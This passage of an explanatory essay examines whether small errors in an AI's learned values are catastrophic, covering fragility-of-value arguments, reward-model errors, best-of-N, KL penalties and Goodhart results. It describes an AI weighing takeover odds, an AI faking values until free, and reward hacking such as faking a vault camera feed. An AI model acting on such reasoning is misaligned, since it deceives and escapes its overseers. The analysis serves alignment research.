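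Neither result requires the AI to have overlooked something people care about. Cross and colleagues report that Neth, in a 2026 review, found the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell insightful but too narrow, because it covers only proxies that omit an attribute. A proxy might include every attribute and still be simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues therefore studied proxies that value everything people value but trade those things off at different rates.

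In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. The AI won't waste anything, so it will end up at a point where it can't improve one without reducing the other, but that could be any such point, including one where it serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them. How bad this kind of error can be depends on the worst of these outcomes, so if people would be happy with all of them, no proxy of this kind can do much harm.

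These theorems show that catastrophic proxies can pass demanding tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

Estimating the probability requires knowing which values training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler ones are more likely, since there is evidence that machine learning favours simplicity. But how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, so one can make the probability of a given proxy as high or as low as one likes by choosing the language. A useful estimate would have to start from what real training does.

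### Fragility, reflection and seizing control

Value fragility implies that if two people's values still differ slightly after careful reflection, a future optimised for one of them would be worth little to the other. Whether people would still disagree after such reflection is a separate question. Two people who differ slightly in temperament might come to share the same values, or they might not.

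If both claims were true of people, almost nobody would see much worth in anyone else's ideal future, because no two people have quite the same values. That seems too pessimistic, since most of us can imagine other people's ideal futures being rather good. Someone who believes in fragility can answer that people's values converge when they reflect and an AI's might not, but then the argument also depends on how AI minds differ from human ones.

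This view also has exceptions. An AI that maximizes paperclips would ruin the future for most people, but it would fully satisfy someone whose only wish was for at least one paperclip to exist. An AI that gave even a little weight to human values might set aside some resources for people, and a small share of a galaxy could be plenty.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The view that small errors in values ruin the outcome isn't enough to establish that claim. It concerns how good the future would be if an AI with slightly wrong values controlled it, and doesn't address whether the AI would try to take control.

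If an AI could take control easily and safely, the fragility of value would hardly affect whether it did. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a future run by people could still gain the last 1% by taking over. Even an AI with excellent values might do so, unless those values included an objection to seizing power.

The fragility of values matters more when a takeover attempt might fail. Suppose an AI maximises its expected score, and a successful takeover is worth 100 to it while a failed one is worth nothing. If a future run by people is worth 99 to the AI, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. But if values are fragile, people's ideal future may be nearly worthless to the AI, just as the AI's ideal future is to them. If a future run by people is worth only 2 to the AI, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 2%.

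This calculation assumes that the AI cares about the distant future and that people would pursue their own values to the extreme. An AI that mostly wanted to finish its current task would have much less to gain from a takeover. People could also make the peaceful option more attractive by credibly promising the AI a share of what it wants.

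## The view that close is good enough

Two friends may disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety, yet neither expects the other's ideal future to be worthless. Grace starts from differences like this, and thinks people would probably still disagree somewhat after reflecting on their values for as long as they liked. If so, "human values" refers to a range of possible values, and an AI could miss one person's exact values and still fall within that range.

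Even one person's values may cover a range. Someone who spent ten years thinking about what matters might reach different conclusions depending on which books they read first. An AI with slightly wrong values might want what that person would have wanted after reading the books in another order.

Grace allows an exception for anyone who thinks a future shaped by their own values would be vastly better than one shaped by a stranger's, and who also expects to shape a small part of the future themselves. They would lose a lot if an AI took over that part, even one with ordinary human values. She finds it far from obvious that anyone is in this position, and says that anyone who is should worry about more general problems than AI.

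### Values that incentives keep in check

A second, wider region contains values that are bad in themselves but that society can tolerate. A shop assistant who is willing to rob the till may leave it alone for years because the owner would notice. Grace observes that even particularly evil people do little that is very objectionable most of the time, because it isn't in their interests. She expects this region to be smaller for advanced AI, which might have less to fear from the police, but still to have some size.

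She makes a similar point about corporations. They seek power and pursue goals that don't match what people want, but their goals overlap with people's enough that many people are glad to have them, and society mostly keeps the problems under control. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation consists of a fairly small number of people who coordinate imperfectly, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. But they expect people to keep building more capable AI systems until some could do so.

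Grace concludes that the question is quantitative. She calls the distance between an AI's values and human values after a particular round of training d. If r is the largest distance people could tolerate, the AI is safe when d is less than r. Developers need the AI to learn human values perfectly only if r is zero, and nobody knows how large r is.

The answer also depends on how fast AI gains influence. In an essay from 2019, she pointed out that the usual fragility argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI systems instead spread gradually through the economy, people can keep modifying and replacing them. The danger then depends on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence. Two people can agree about how far an AI's values are from human values and still disagree about the danger, because one imagines a sudden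 takeover and the other a slow change.

### Why the distance might be small

Grace gives two reasons d could be large. An AI learns from a limited number of examples, and training might accidentally produce an AI that pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. The real values of such an AI could be almost anything, so she accepts that d would probably be too large in that case. She finds it plausible that d is very small if developers can avoid creating such an AI.

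Part of her reason is that more data shrinks the error. Suppose an AI learns how much people value a quiet street, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each person's answer is typically off by 10 points at random. The average of 100 answers will typically be off by 1 point, and the average of 10,000 answers by 0.1.

Jenner and Treutlein don't think a shortage of examples is the main problem, because people can make the same mistake every time. Suppose everyone visits the street in the early morning, before the traffic starts, and so rates it 5 points too high. With n answers,

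typical error = √(10²/n + 5²).

The error is about 5.1 points after 100 answers and still 5 points after 10,000.

Grace also suggests that people learn their values largely from examples. A child works out a general idea of kindness from a limited number of kind and unkind acts. If differences between people arise this way, an AI's errors might be about as large as those differences. Developers could then reduce those errors by giving the AI more examples than any child sees.

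A reader who commented on her list doubted this. People's values come partly from emotions that nobody else can observe, and their behaviour includes mistakes and accidents. An AI that learns from the behaviour might mistake these for values, for example by concluding that a family who often lose their keys value losing them.

Grace also challenges her opponents to describe values that are close enough to human values for an AI to have them after a lot of training, yet still catastrophic. She doesn't know of any. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more than joy, and she doubts that either would ruin the universe. One candidate she suggests is an AI that sees how little people do to change the world, concludes that they like it as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it. The food-and-water example partly supports her, since slightly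 wrong weights did little harm there, but adding instead of multiplying destroyed all the value. Jenner and Treutlein would answer her challenge with the faked camera picture.

### Faces without noses

Grace uses faces to explain why it matters that Yudkowsky's examples delete whole components of human values. By his reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. But AI systems trained to produce faces almost never leave out the nose.

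Her evidence is a website of computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist. She shows eight that she didn't select for quality, and says that almost none on the site have anything obviously wrong with their anatomy, though she admits she once saw a face made of neon green goo.

A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes different kinds of mistakes. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan when Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2009. Her 2019 essay added that even a written description might be fairly good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years, instead of one writer spending an hour imagining how it could go wrong.

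The portraits come from a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to tell those images from real photographs. Training improves both until the generator's images closely resemble the photographs. The finished generator then makes new portraits of the same general kind, without searching for the most face-like image possible.

Jenner and Treutlein think this difference undermines the comparison. The portraits show that AI can produce more of something it has seen many times. But people also want AI to do things better than any human has done them, and there are no examples of that to copy. The obvious method is to train a judge and search for whatever it scores highest. Current judges fail under such a search. For example, the image a face detector scores highest isn't a face.

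An AI that learned to imitate a thousand good security guards would lock doors and call the police. The SmartVault's AI instead searches for the plan that its reward model scores highest, so the reward model is in the same position as the face detector.

Some defenders of the comparison answer that useful image generators don't simply maximise a detector's score. Many newer ones combine a model of what real images look like with a second model that steers the result towards what the user asked for. An AI could similarly look for good plans among fairly normal ones.

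This helps, but it can also rule out good plans. Suppose the SmartVault's AI subtracts a penalty of 30 from the mark of any plan unlike those that human guards use. An ordinary plan with a mark of 90 now beats a faked recording with a mark of 99, which falls to 69. But a brilliant new way of protecting the diamond, with a mark of 98, falls to 68 and also loses, because the penalty applies to any unusual plan, whether it works or cheats.

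The face comparison is therefore good evidence about AI systems that mostly imitate people, but weaker evidence about an AI that has to find the first cure for a disease, since no collection of existing cures contains the answer.

### Would people pass the same test?

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people, using Yudkowsky's examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeats the best experiences forever, or one in which people have wonderful experiences inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would ruin the future almost as thoroughly as an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

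Carlsmith says it is a strong and convenient hypothesis that people's values converge when they reflect, and that nobody has yet defended it. People have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, which AI systems don't share, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make people's values converge.

He also notices that some reasons for distrusting an AI's reflection apply to people. Soares expects the first AI minds to be made of parts that fit together badly, with final goals that depend on accidents in how those minds reorganize themselves. Human minds seem rather similar. Experience corrects false beliefs, as when someone touches a stove they thought was cold, but nothing similar corrects a person or an AI that settles on the wrong values.

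In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Scott Alexander compares moral systems to railway lines around San Francisco. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Everyday morality is like the shared stretch, because almost every system approves of charity and condemns stealing from the poor.

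AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a 2024 page written mainly by Grace herself, presents these differences as a reason to fear AI. A utilitarian and a Christian might work together to reduce poverty today. But with far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss, so an AI that faithfully served one of them could be a catastrophe for the other, unless reflection brought the two to agree.

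The comparison with people is a problem for those who believe value is fragile. If people could live well in futures shaped by one another's values, then a future can be good even when the values behind it are slightly off, and r is greater than zero. If they couldn't, then human control of the future is dangerous too, and an AI with values within the human range would be no worse. But neither answer shows that a real AI's values would fall within that range. Two people who disagree about boredom were both once children with parents, and they probably agree about thousands of things neither has ever thought to mention, which an AI may not share.

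Carlsmith thinks that many people, if given control of the universe, would do far better with it than an AI that wanted paperclips. He suggests studying where the fragility argument fails when applied to differences between people's values, for clues about where it might fail for AI. He also thinks much of the apparent danger comes from imagining anyone, human or machine, as dictator of the universe. Neighbours with different values can live together partly because none of them will ever have that much power.

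He thinks spreading power among several AI systems wouldn't be enough. If some of them wanted only staples and others only thumbtacks, they might reach a peaceful agreement that left no room for people. A reader of the essay replied that the general worry about powerful strangers would also count against population growth, which fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even in selfish terms, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

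### Barnett's argument from language models

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in 2023 that language models had made part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the middle of it, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her, because he forgot to say that he wanted her alive and unhurt. GPT-4, a language model released that year, usually does what people mean without needing such conditions spelled out, and it gives sensible answers to ethical questions.

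Barnett says developers need some way to specify which outcomes are valuable, and that GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Developers can also ask GPT-4 about an outcome and use its answer to train another system, which might not work with an AI that understood human values but lied about them or didn't answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 is itself good, and he leaves open whether an AI would be motivated by such judgments.

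### How well models match human judgements

Some measurements support Barnett. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings and those of GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. At that correlation, one set of ratings accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still be wrong. If people rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is exactly 1, although each of the model's ratings is 2 points too high.

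Models can also reach the same verdict as people in a different way. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the same stories to five language models and two groups of people, of 125 and 742. In the stories, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in these cases in the same order as people did.

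But the models rated the whistleblowers' motives as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, judgements of the doctor's character also depended less on whether the doctor seemed to have competitive motives. The ratings hardly changed when Wu and Dreher gave the models the narratives and demographic profiles of both human groups.

This could matter for a model used as a judge of values. Suppose an ambitious doctor reports a rival's fraud in order to take the rival's job. A model that gives too little weight to that motive might agree with people about most whistleblowers but not about this doctor.

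The choice of test cases can also make models look better. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison in which models outperformed people at recognising moral values in text. That comparison relied on strict majority votes among human judges, which left out many of the ambiguous cases.

Models tend to be overconfident on questions that divide people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses tests based on the Moral Machine, an online study that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models' answers closely match people's overall preferences but exaggerate them and are almost fixed. If 60% of people would spare the pedestrians and a model spares them every time, its answers match the majority view but don't reflect the other 40%. The models' agreement with people also varies with the language of the question.

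Some of the measured agreement and disagreement may come from the tests themselves. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A person whose moral views changed with the labels would seem not to have understood the question. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold.

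One finding goes against the hope that models will come steadily closer to people as they improve. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into types such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to the concerns that liberals stress, and less to those that conservatives stress. Across all the major developers, larger and more capable models differed more from the human average.

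The study used only one human sample and couldn't establish whether training on human feedback had caused the difference. Values can also move away from the average and stay within the human range. Liberal Americans differ from the national average in the same direction, and most conservatives don't regard them as a threat to all future value.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett doesn't depend on whether these judgements are accurate. He says he always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to predict what people would approve of, since that is a fact about the world. In his view, the hard part is getting the AI to pursue what people would approve of. A con artist, for example, may understand exactly what a widow hopes for and use that knowledge to take her savings.

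Another critic questioned how much a model that can answer questions about value helps, since developers could always have phoned a stranger and asked what was good, and nobody thought that this solved the problem. In Barnett's favour, a model can answer millions of such questions during training, far more than a stranger could. But an AI trained on those answers would be trying to satisfy another learned judge, and a hard search might find plans that the judge wrongly approves of.

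Barnett's defenders also asked how anyone knows that current models merely predict human preferences. When a model follows an instruction as the user meant it, predicting a good response and giving one are almost the same act. People, too, may come to care about kindness partly by learning which acts others call kind.

Ordinary requests can't settle this, because a model that cared about the user and a model that only sought the user's approval would usually give the same answer. Their answers would differ if the user disliked the helpful answer or couldn't tell that a pleasing one was false.

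## The view that what matters is where the errors lie

Jenner and Treutlein base their reply to Grace on cases where people can't tell a good result from one that only looks good. They agree with her that some small differences between an AI's values and human values are harmless. But they worry about an AI whose learned values are nearly right in situations that people easily understand and completely wrong in a few others, such as when a faked camera image shows a diamond that is no longer there.

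Grace's main examples are differences between people. Two neighbours may disagree a little about justice, freedom and many other things, but both would be appalled to learn that a machine had faked the picture from their security camera. Jenner and Treutlein therefore think that differences between people are more like uniformly small errors. If so, people's ability to live with one another's values is only weak evidence that they could live with a concentrated error.

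### Why small errors everywhere do little harm

The harmless case has a three-line proof. Suppose the proxy U′ is within ε of the true objective U for every plan, where ε is some small number. Let x\* be the truly best plan and x′ the plan that the proxy ranks best. Then:

- U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε, because the proxy is off by at most ε at x′.
- U′(x′) ≥ U′(x\*), because the proxy ranks x′ best.
- U′(x\*) ≥ U(x\*) − ε, because the proxy is off by at most ε at x\*.

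Together these give U(x′) ≥ U(x\*) − 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. If every score is within 0.01 of the truth, the AI loses at most 0.02, however many plans it compares. At the railway junction, the proxy that was slightly wrong in every case was off by at most 0.15, so its regret could not have exceeded 0.3. The actual regret was 0.2.

The proof uses only the proxy's errors about two plans. Regret is at most the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen plan plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. Errors about other plans don't add to this limit, so a judge does no harm by underrating a terrible plan.

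The proof also shows that a large loss requires a large error. If an AI loses 0.9 by following its proxy, the proxy must be off by at least 0.45 on one of those two plans. This helps to reconcile Grace with Yudkowsky, because his examples must contain a large error somewhere. A mind without boredom greatly overrates a future that repeats one experience forever. The AI that added food and water instead of multiplying them had almost the right weights, but it gave a score of 0.6 to a world with food and no water, which was worth nothing.

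### One bad plan in a hundred thousand

Suppose the SmartVault's AI can choose among a million plans, and the judge's score is within 0.01 of the true value for all but ten of them. Those ten fake the picture, and the judge gives them a score of 1 although they are worth 0. The best honest plan is worth 0.98, so it can't score more than 0.99.

The judge's average error is at most

(999,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 1) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.01.

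On this measure, the judge is about as accurate as one that is off by 0.01 on every plan. An AI using that other judge would lose at most 0.02, but an AI that compares all the plans using this judge will choose a fake and lose 0.98.

An AI that considers fewer plans may do well. If it draws n plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks a fake is 1 − 0.99999^n, which is about 0.1% for 100 plans, 1% for 1,000, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000.

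Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. An inspector who examined 1,000 plans at random would have a 99% chance of encountering no fakes. Even if the inspector did encounter one, they would agree with the judge's perfect score if they evaluated the plan by its picture.

### Why human judgement leaves errors of this kind

More human ratings would not remove the ten errors, because people would make the same mistake about a convincing fake each time. Jenner and Treutlein conclude that a model would be unsafe to optimise even if it perfectly predicted which of two plans people would prefer.

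Correcting a reward model also tends to leave the errors that people can't see. Suppose a model badly overrates 1,000 plans, and people can recognise 990 of them as bad. Developers retrain the model until it scores those 990 correctly. Its average error falls, but the ten fakes that people can't recognise still have the highest scores, so a search through all the plans does as much damage as before.

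In the discussion below their reply, one of the pair gave a similar reason for worrying less about a shortage of training examples. The mistakes it causes are often visible, so developers could see that a model wasn't ready and hold it back. A less confident reader replied that developers already release models without being able to tell whether they have the right values.

Jenner and Treutlein add, as Yudkowsky does, that an AI's knowledge of what people want would help only if developers could make the AI act on it.

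### What a low average error guarantees

Chatbots can use much the same procedure as the search in the vault. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much can go wrong when the reward model has a low average error.

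They measure the error by squaring the difference between the score and the true value for each answer, then averaging over the answers that the language model tends to write. If e² stands for this average, then e is a typical error. Leaving out constants, they prove that

regret ≤ A/N + √(N × e²),

where A is larger if the language model seldom writes good answers. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a bigger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows, because a bigger sample is also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

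The second term is a real danger, because Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is about that large in some cases. Suppose e is 0.01, so that e² is 0.0001. A reward model could have this average squared error by being off by 0.1 on one answer in 100, by 0.5 on one in 2,500, or by 1 on one in 10,000, and exactly right about the rest. A search through N answers has a good chance of finding an error that occurs once in N, and that error can be as large as √N × 0.01. The possible loss therefore grows from small to total as the search gets longer, even though the average error stays the same.

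Even when N is chosen to balance the two terms ideally, best-of-N can do worse than necessary. In the worst cases, its regret shrinks only in proportion to e^(2/3), which is about 0.046 when e is 0.01. Huang and colleagues show that another method can make regret shrink in proportion to e, and that no method can improve on that in general.

Their method picks at random from the answers that score above a threshold, rather than always taking the top one. An answer twice as far above the threshold is twice as likely to be picked. This limits how much more common any answer can become, so an answer that was extremely rare at the start stays rare, however high its score.

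In the vault, suppose that the honest plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.98, and that the judge scores them correctly. One setting of the cautious method picks only plans that score above about 0.88 and makes a plan with a perfect score 24 times as likely as it was. The chance of picking one of the ten fakes is then about 0.02%, and the average true value is 0.95. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 plans would give an average of 0.97, but keeping the highest-scoring of 100,000 would give 0.36. The cautious method's average stays at 0.95 however many more plans it draws.

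Another approach is to stop searching early enough. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction in which each bidder estimates an item's value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer among many often scores highest because the reward model overrated it.

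Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true value changes direction at most once as N increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, they recommend finding the peak and stopping there.

The theorem seems too broad as stated, since it places almost no limit on how the true value may depend on the score. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score is between the 30th and 70th percentiles or between the 97th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true value falls from 0.46 for the best of two answers to 0.30 for the best of five, rises to 0.57 for the best of thirty, and falls again to 0.37 for the best of a thousand. The single turning point does hold for best-of-N in cases like the vault, where true value rises with the score up to some level and collapses above it.

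Finding the peak also takes information that the vault's owner lacks. The method of Khalaf and colleagues uses a set of examples with both proxy scores and true scores, which the owner can't provide without knowing which plans are fakes. A safer option is to stop earlier. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a pessimistic stopping rule that prevented the true reward from falling in every test. Using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the test environment.

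Huang and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. It depends on the reward model's error relative to the truth, but developers who train on human ratings can measure only its error relative to those ratings.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract from the AI's score a penalty that grows as the AI's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*. If P(x) is the probability that the new model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original model did, the divergence is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new model often does things that the original almost never did.

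The hope is that a reward model is accurate about behaviour like the behaviour it was trained on. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty for departing from that behaviour can fail if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than one might expect. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since some people have thousands of times the average, whereas human height is light-tailed and nobody is three times as tall as average.

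Their proof constructs a model that behaves almost exactly like the original but, on a tiny share of occasions, produces an output with an enormous score. The table gives the KL divergence of such a model for two invented distributions of scores. The original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one. In every row, the new model's average score is at least 10 points higher than the original's.

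| Score that the rare outputs exceed | How often the new model produces them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the new model can gain the 10 points with almost no penalty by making the outputs rarer and their scores more extreme. This doesn't work with the light tail, where the penalty stays near 10 because a score of 1,000,000 was so improbable that producing it even occasionally counts as a huge change.

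If the extreme scores come from errors, the new model gets a higher average score without producing better work. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, meaning only that the AI ends up no more useful than the original model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar result in a model trained on legal questions, whose proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. Such a result wastes the training, but it is disastrous only if the overrated outputs do serious damage.

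Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They tested two public reward models on 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a model produced the best text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35, and it would gain less than 0.03 points.

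This is fairly good evidence that extreme, easy-to-reach errors were uncommon in those two reward models. It doesn't rule them out, because there are more than 10^2000 possible texts of the length searched. The finding also might not apply to an AI trained on profit, because profits and losses in financial markets are heavy-tailed.

The other condition, that errors be unrelated to true value, probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation even though the tails they measured looked light. In their example, a judge scores excellent and terrible outputs exactly right, but its scores for middling outputs vary widely in both directions. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Almost all of the very highest scores still go to middling outputs that the judge overrated, because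 excellent outputs are rarer than these.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens when errors and true value are related. They first assume that both follow bell curves. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and the covariance between them is c, then among outputs with very high scores, each extra point of score brings on average

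(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

points of true value. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is 0.8, so most of the improvement is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the true value keeps rising whenever it varies more than the error does. They call this benign, even though the score becomes a poor guide to which of the top outputs is better.

Outside that case, the formula can give a negative result. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score comes with a drop of a quarter of a point in true value. A negative covariance means that the judge tends to overrate the worst outputs most. Sensor tampering fits this pattern because the score is furthest from the truth when the diamond is gone.

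In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, which combines this pattern with heavy-tailed errors, the true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. In one version, the true value averages 1 over all outputs but only about 0.0001 among those scoring above 100, and a lighter tail reduces the second average to about 0.000001. So whether a proxy is safe depends on whether the overrated outputs are bad ones, as well as on the shape of the tail.

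The vault fails for a different reason from the model in the table. Its scores can't exceed 1, so no single fake can raise the average by much, and penalizing KL divergence does protect against fakes. If the original AI chose among the million plans at random, an AI that faked the picture half the time would have a KL divergence of about 5. A limit of 0.05 would keep fakes below 1% of the AI's choices, but it would also keep the AI from getting much better at guarding the diamond.

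Laidlaw and colleagues found a condition under which improvement on the proxy guarantees real improvement. It depends on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the original behaviour, and on a measure of distance called χ² (chi-squared), which penalises unfamiliar situations more heavily than KL divergence does. With gains measured in standard deviations of the original rewards,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r.

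The AI must also stay within situations that the original behaviour sometimes reaches. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8, the proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the AI learns to spend all its time in the better-scoring half of the situations it used to visit. The proxy gain is then 0.8 and χ² is 1, so the true gain is at least 0.25. If the AI keeps only the best-scoring tenth, the proxy gain rises to 1.75, but χ² rises to 9 and a positive true gain is no longer guaranteed. If r were 0.95, the same selection would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.86.

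They also show that it matters whether the AI has to stay close to the original AI's decisions or to the situations those decisions lead to. In one test, which used a simulator of patients with diabetes, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An AI can give only slightly less insulin than the original at each decision, and over time the patient's blood sugar will drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual decisions therefore failed to improve on the original AI in this test. A penalty on unusual situations, including unusual blood sugar, raised the true reward from the original AI's −72.6 to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. With no penalty, the result was −599.

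These figures come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. The vault's owner couldn't choose the strength this way without knowing which plans were fakes.

### Whether the AI can reach a faked picture

In the million-plan example, the AI's list includes ten perfect fakes. A critic could fairly ask how they got there, since an AI that has never produced a fake may have no way of learning to produce one, even if the judge would reward it.

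Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give this objection some mathematical support in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They study the usual way of training a language model on rewards, which makes an output more likely if it scores above the current average. The size of the change depends on how likely the output already is, so a high score for something the model almost never writes has little effect.

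They prove that if the proxy is wrong only about sufficiently rare outputs, training on it produces nearly the same model as training on the true reward. The longer training continues, the rarer those outputs must be. In one example based on their formula, with errors of size 1, the two models' output probabilities stay within 1% of each other if the original model produces the misjudged outputs less than about once in a million tries. After twice as much training, the limit is about once in 24 billion. The ten fakes make up one plan in 100,000, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them in either case. The fakes might still have little effect on training, because the theorem's condition is sufficient for safety but may be stricter than necessary.

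The proof also simplifies real training. It uses a simpler kind of model than a neural network, covers a single question, and assumes that each update is calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples.

Shang and colleagues show that some errors help. Suppose a vault AI usually locks the door, which is worth 0.5, and occasionally tries a better plan worth 0.98. Because locking the door scores above average, training may make the AI do it more often, and the AI then takes a very long time to adopt the better plan. A judge who wrongly scored door-locking 0 would push the AI away from it sooner. The harm an error does therefore depends on what the AI already tends to do as well as on the size of the error.

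The usual test of a reward model measures how often it ranks answers correctly, so all mistakes count equally. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to mistakes that are harmful according to their theory. Their measures were usually better at predicting how well a language model would perform after RLHF, although the predictions were sometimes still weak.

Experiments with other kinds of AI are less reassuring. In the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway could go fast while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the plan was rare under the original behaviour, but training still found it. Such an AI can reach an unusual plan through small steps that each raise its score a little.

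An AI may also be able to do things in use that it could not do in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a change of this kind in terms of "distinguishing" situations, where pursuing the proxy would give a noticeably different result from pursuing the true goal. These are a small share of the situations in training and a larger share of those the AI meets in use. For example, a vault AI might train in a building where it can't access the camera's wiring, then work in one where the same computer controls the locks and the video feed. Its score would be a good guide in the first building, even if the AI tried thousands of plans there.

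### Whether the AI looks for one

An AI that can fake the picture might never consider doing so. Grace describes systems that make some outcome more likely in ordinary ways, without looking for strange ones. Jenner and Treutlein agree that this is possible for a goal such as driving a car across town, but they think harder goals are different. If humanity has never managed to do something, such as preventing every disease, then an AI that reliably does it must find a new method. People would have less experience to help them judge that method, and it might include steps they would reject if they understood them.

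They also expect competition to make goals harder to achieve. An AI that places advertisements well might help one party win an election by fairly ordinary means. Once the other party has one too, neither has an advantage, so each has a reason to use an AI that searches more widely for ways to win.

This argument doesn't show that every hard problem requires a search through ways of impressing the judge. For example, an AI could look through billions of molecules for a new drug while people test the promising ones by a fixed procedure that it can't influence. Its search would cover many molecules but few, if any, ways to tamper with the tests. Searching for solutions is harder to separate from searching for ways to tamper when the AI's task is to act in the world, because guarding a diamond and faking its picture can involve the same doors, lights and cameras.

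People could also stop using stronger systems when the results turned bad. Jenner and Treutlein accept that most people wouldn't knowingly build an AI that leads to a bad outcome, but they worry that people might not notice the danger, or that a method that had always worked might suddenly fail in a more capable system, when it is too late to fix. They think it's an open question whether trial and error will keep working until AI systems can take over the research needed to make their successors safe.

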